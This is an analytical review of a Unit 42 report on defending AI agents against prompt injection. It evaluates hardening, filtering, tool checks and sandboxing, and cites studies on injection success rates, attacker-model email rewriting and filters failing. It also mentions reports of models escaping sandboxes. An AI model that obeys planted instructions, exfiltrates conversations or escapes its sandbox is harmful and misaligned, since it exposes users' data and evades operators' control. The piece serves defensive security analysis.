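Unit 42 recommends five defenses. Prompt hardening gives the agents stricter instructions, and content filtering inspects the text that goes into and comes out of them. Tool input sanitization checks the values a tool receives, tool vulnerability scanning looks for flaws in a tool's code, and code executor sandboxing restricts the programs an agent runs. Unit 42 matches them to its nine scenarios as follows:

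| Scenario | Hardening | Filtering | Input checks | Scanning | Sandboxing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of agents | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Agents' instructions | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Tool schemas | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Private server | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Files from the host | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Cloud access token | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| SQL injection | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| BOLA | | | | ✓ | |
| Indirect injection | ✓ | ✓ | | | |

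The table shows where Unit 42 expects each defense to help. The team promises to analyze how effective the defenses are but publishes no measurements. It provides hardened instructions for both versions of the assistant and calls them insufficient, but doesn't report how many of the nine attacks still worked against them.

Hardening makes the model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions. Safe tools and a tight sandbox limit the damage when it does. For example, a program can't fetch a token from an address that the network blocks, however persuasive the request was. A filter also works outside the model, but it can stop a stolen password from getting out only if it detects it. Unit 42 lists only hardening and filtering for four scenarios, including the indirect injection.

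### Prompt hardening

Unit 42 advises developers to forbid agents from disclosing their instructions, coworkers and tool schemas, to define each agent's job narrowly, and to limit tool calls to the expected kinds of input.

Clear rules do affect how models behave. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested email assistants on 100 threads. Each thread contained one request within the assistant's authority and one the user hadn't approved, such as confirming a deal with an outside company. GPT-5.2 sent the unapproved message in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

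However, nobody was attacking the assistants in that test. An attacker who knows or guesses the rule can claim to have the approval it requires. A rule can also fail without such a claim, as the supervisor agent's secrecy rule did in Unit 42's energy-management test. The advice about tool inputs is sound, but the check belongs in the tool's code, so that it doesn't depend on the model.

### Content filtering

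Amazon's filter stopped every attack in the same test, which is Unit 42's best evidence for filtering. But the team had developed those attacks with the filter off, so the result doesn't show how well the filter would work against an attacker who had prepared for it.

Filters have more trouble when an attack looks like ordinary business. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection filter, on 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. In one email the clause claimed that the assistant was authorized to act, and in the other it made a neutral request. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two apart, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

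This test is hard, perhaps unfairly, because the filters saw only the email, while what the assistant was allowed to do depended on what the user had told it. But many deployed filters also lack that context. For the same reason, Unit 42 is right to leave filtering out of the BOLA row, where the request itself looks harmless.

### Checking and scanning the tools

Input sanitization works well against the SQL injection. If the function accepts only a whole number of days, the attacker's command never reaches the database.

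The web reader is harder to protect with input sanitization. Unit 42 recommends checking each input's type, format and range and handling special characters, but a private server's address passes all of those checks because it is valid. The tool has to check where the address leads and refuse destinations inside the company's network.

Vulnerability scanning happens before an attack. Unit 42 recommends static analysis (reading the source code), dynamic analysis (probing the running program), and checking outside libraries for known flaws. A developer still has to fix any problems these methods find. A scanner has a good chance of spotting the SQL injection flaw.

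BOLA is the only scenario for which Unit 42 lists scanning alone, although its own research found such flaws hard to detect automatically. An ownership check in the database command fixes the flaw, but it isn't among the five defenses. A developer who followed the table literally could scan the tool, get a clean result and still show Ana Ben's transactions.

### Sandboxing the code interpreter

Unit 42's advice on sandboxing is its most specific:

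- **Network:** allow connections only to the outside domains the program needs, and block private addresses and the metadata service.
- **Shared folders:** don't share broad locations such as a whole project directory, and keep temporary files in memory.
- **Privileges:** remove special powers that Linux can grant a program, such as loading modules into the core of the operating system.
- **System calls:** block risky requests to the operating system, such as attaching a new file system.
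- **Resource quotas:** cap processor time and memory, so a runaway program can't exhaust the machine.

The first two would stop the attacks that Unit 42 demonstrated. The attacker's program does not break out of its container in either code interpreter scenario. Reduced privileges and blocked system calls protect against escape, and quotas protect against resource overload. Unit 42 tested neither threat in its nine scenarios.

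Sandbox escape is still worth guarding against. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic's November 2026 model was less prone to escaping sandboxes in controlled tests. Despite this improvement, developers now have to consider the model itself, as well as outside attackers, when they set up a container. A sandbox also can't protect data the program legitimately needs. The chart program has to read the customer's portfolio, so a malicious version can read it too.

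### Do the layers add up?

Unit 42 concludes that no single defense is enough and recommends layering several, an approach called defense in depth. Layering helps less if the defenses fail against the same attacks.

As a hypothetical example, if hardened instructions and a filter each stop 90% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through and the second layer adds nothing. Overlap is a real concern here because both defenses usually depend on how a model interprets the text, so a malicious request that the agent treats as legitimate may well get past the filter too.

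Hardening and a blocked network address make a better pair because they fail independently, the first because of wording that fools the model and the second because of a mistake in the network rule. By this standard, the defenses in Unit 42's table provide real depth against the cloud token scenario and much less against the indirect injection scenario.

Layers can also interfere with each other. In their survey of 128 papers, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sanitizer that strips out safety instructions that a later safeguard relies on. They argue that developers need to design the layers together.

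### Tests against indirect injection

*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the measurements that Unit 42 left out. The researchers tested a simulated banking assistant on 576 cases, combining 16 user tasks, nine attacker goals for each task and four types of planted instruction. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the tool the attacker wanted. Across nine openly available models with no added defense, between 82% and 100% of the attacks succeeded.

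The researchers report results for six defenses on three of the models. Some resemble prompt hardening, such as warning the model about injections or marking outside text. Others resemble filtering, such as searching for suspicious keywords or having a second model judge the text. On Qwen3-14B, the most resistant of the nine models, attacks succeeded 81.9% of the time without a defense and between 83.0% and 88.7% of the time with one. Across the 18 combinations of model and defense, attacks succeeded more often than with no defense in 14, equally often in three and slightly less often in one.

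Zhu and colleagues suggest that the added text distracts the model. That could explain why a warning backfires, but it is less plausible for a filter, because one that only removes or blocks text should rarely make an attack more likely to work. The increases in attack success may partly be due to chance or to how the researchers built the defenses. The evidence that the defenses failed to help is more convincing than the evidence that they did harm. Even so, the models tested are small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

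Zhu and colleagues got better results with a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity at the point where it reads a tool's result. When set to falsely flag 5% of harmless cases, the classifier caught between 86% and 100% of hijacked ones, depending on the model. The training and test cases came from the same experiment, so it might catch fewer attacks of a new kind. Developers who rent a model through a company's online service usually can't see its internal activity, so they can't use this method.

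Attackers who adapt their methods to a published defense have repeatedly defeated it.

### Can a defense ever rule out injection?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some failures are unavoidable. Suppose an agent receives an email asking for a travel refund and stating that the department head has approved it. If the agent has no way to check, a true email and a false one look identical, so the agent must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both cases. An attacker then succeeds with probability *p*, and the agent refuses an honest employee with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 100%, so making the agent more suspicious lowers the first and raises the second by the same amount.

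The solution is to verify the claim, for example by looking up the approval in a record that the sender can't edit. The proof doesn't show that every agent will face claims it can't verify, hence the "may" in the title. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect such claims to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

The trade-off is milder for the investment assistant than the argument suggests. The database can verify who owns a transaction, so protecting Ben's record doesn't restrict honest customers. An assistant that summarizes news never needs to send a customer's conversation to an unknown website, so a firm rule against it blocks little legitimate work. The trade-off is severe only when the same action is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the agent can't tell which.

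Their experiment shows how much persistence helps an attacker. In 150 scenarios, a model wrote emails to get an assistant to send a message that the user hadn't authorized. It had three separate runs at each scenario, and in each run it could revise its emails after every failure for up to 15 rounds. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Both attacker and target were Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best emails also worked on GPT-5.4 63.3% of the time without further changes.

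### Injection results for current models

Leading models have clearly improved since then, but the results depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

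In June, according to Digital Applied (2026), attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 in coding, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that the closely related Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's safety tests from September, reports that the model matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every injection test. But in agent tests without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. That matters for Unit 42's scenarios because the attacker is the user in eight of the nine. A model that resists text planted in a web page may still comply when a user asks for something harmful.

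Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the October 2026 model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones. If each indirect attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of working, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide to the risk from a small failure rate when attacks are easy to repeat.

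PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* may have the tests closest to the investment assistant. The benchmark uses office work such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. It knows of no other benchmark that has recorded a successful attack on that model. Today's models would probably resist many of Unit 42's original inputs, but a company would still be unwise to rely on that resistance alone to protect its customers' records.

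### Measures beyond the five

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards for each stage of an agent's work: filters when it reads, checks on its plan before it acts, and permission gates and sandboxes when it uses tools. Unit 42's five defenses don't include a check on the plan. They also leave out or barely develop several other measures that would help in the report's scenarios, though each of these has drawbacks.

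With **data tracking**, the program labels each piece of data by where it came from and who may see it, and the labels follow the data through the agent's work. In the ninth scenario, the conversation would carry a "private" label, and the program would block any request that sent it to an outside site. Kim and colleagues warn that tracking slows agents down and that labels tend to spread. A summary that draws on one private item becomes private too, and eventually the agent can do very little. None of the six coding and web agents they examined used this method.

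*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends that an agent write its whole plan before it reads any outside content, and shows how to do this in both CrewAI and AutoGen. For a news request, the plan might be to fetch one page, summarize it and reply. Text that an attacker planted on that page could still distort the summary, but it couldn't add a step that contacts the attacker's site.

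Del Rosario and colleagues also advise giving the agent only the tools it needs for the current step, but the agent needs the web reader to read the news, and that is the tool the attacker wants to misuse. The program therefore has to set the address in advance as well as the tool. A fixed plan also works poorly when something unexpected happens, and it doesn't protect against a malicious customer, because the agent bases its plan on the customer's request.

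**Limiting outbound requests.** Unit 42 recommends this for the code interpreter but not for the web reader, although the attack uses the reader to send out the stolen conversation. If the reader could open only approved news sites, the compromised site might be on the list, but the attacker's own site wouldn't be. The theft would then fail unless the attacker could also collect data through an approved site. However, the news agent would miss anything published elsewhere.

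**Short-lived credentials.** Unit 42 mentions services that manage secrets but doesn't elaborate. A stolen token is less useful if it expires in minutes, but an attacker who can still reach the metadata service can request another. Limiting the service account's permissions would help more. Kim and colleagues describe vaults that keep credentials away from the agent, but note that many frameworks steer developers toward storing keys unencrypted in the program's settings, and that sharing secrets safely among several agents is difficult.

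**Human approval.** An assistant could ask for approval before it buys shares or sends data to a new site. Kim and colleagues point out that people who see too many approval requests start accepting them without thought, and that many users can't judge the risk. In most of Unit 42's scenarios, the user is the attacker and would approve the action. Someone at the company would have to decide instead, which would be too slow for routine requests.

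### The publisher's interest

Unit 42 recommends its parent company's products at the start of the report, in the section on content filtering, and in the conclusion. In the conclusion, it states that "general-purpose security mechanisms alone are insufficient" and that organizations must adopt purpose-built products such as Prisma AIRS. The parent company sells content filtering, which Unit 42 lists as a defense for eight of the nine scenarios. This makes the missing measurements matter more, because without them readers can't check whether the product outperforms a free filter or a well-configured network.

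Ordinary software security handles the five scenarios that attack through tools. Blocking private addresses protects the internal server and the cloud token, narrowing the shared folder protects the credential files, and writing the database functions properly stops the SQL injection and the BOLA attack. These measures don't require an AI security product, and they keep working even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

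The company's claim has more merit for the other four scenarios, where no database rule can control which questions about itself an agent answers. Even there, the need for filters is limited. If a developer keeps passwords and other secrets out of the agents' instructions, a customer who extracts those instructions does little harm. Restricting where the web reader can connect would block the usual way to send out a stolen conversation. Filters are a reasonable addition, and Amazon's results suggest that they stop at least unprepared attackers, but a company with a limited budget should fix its tools and network rules first.
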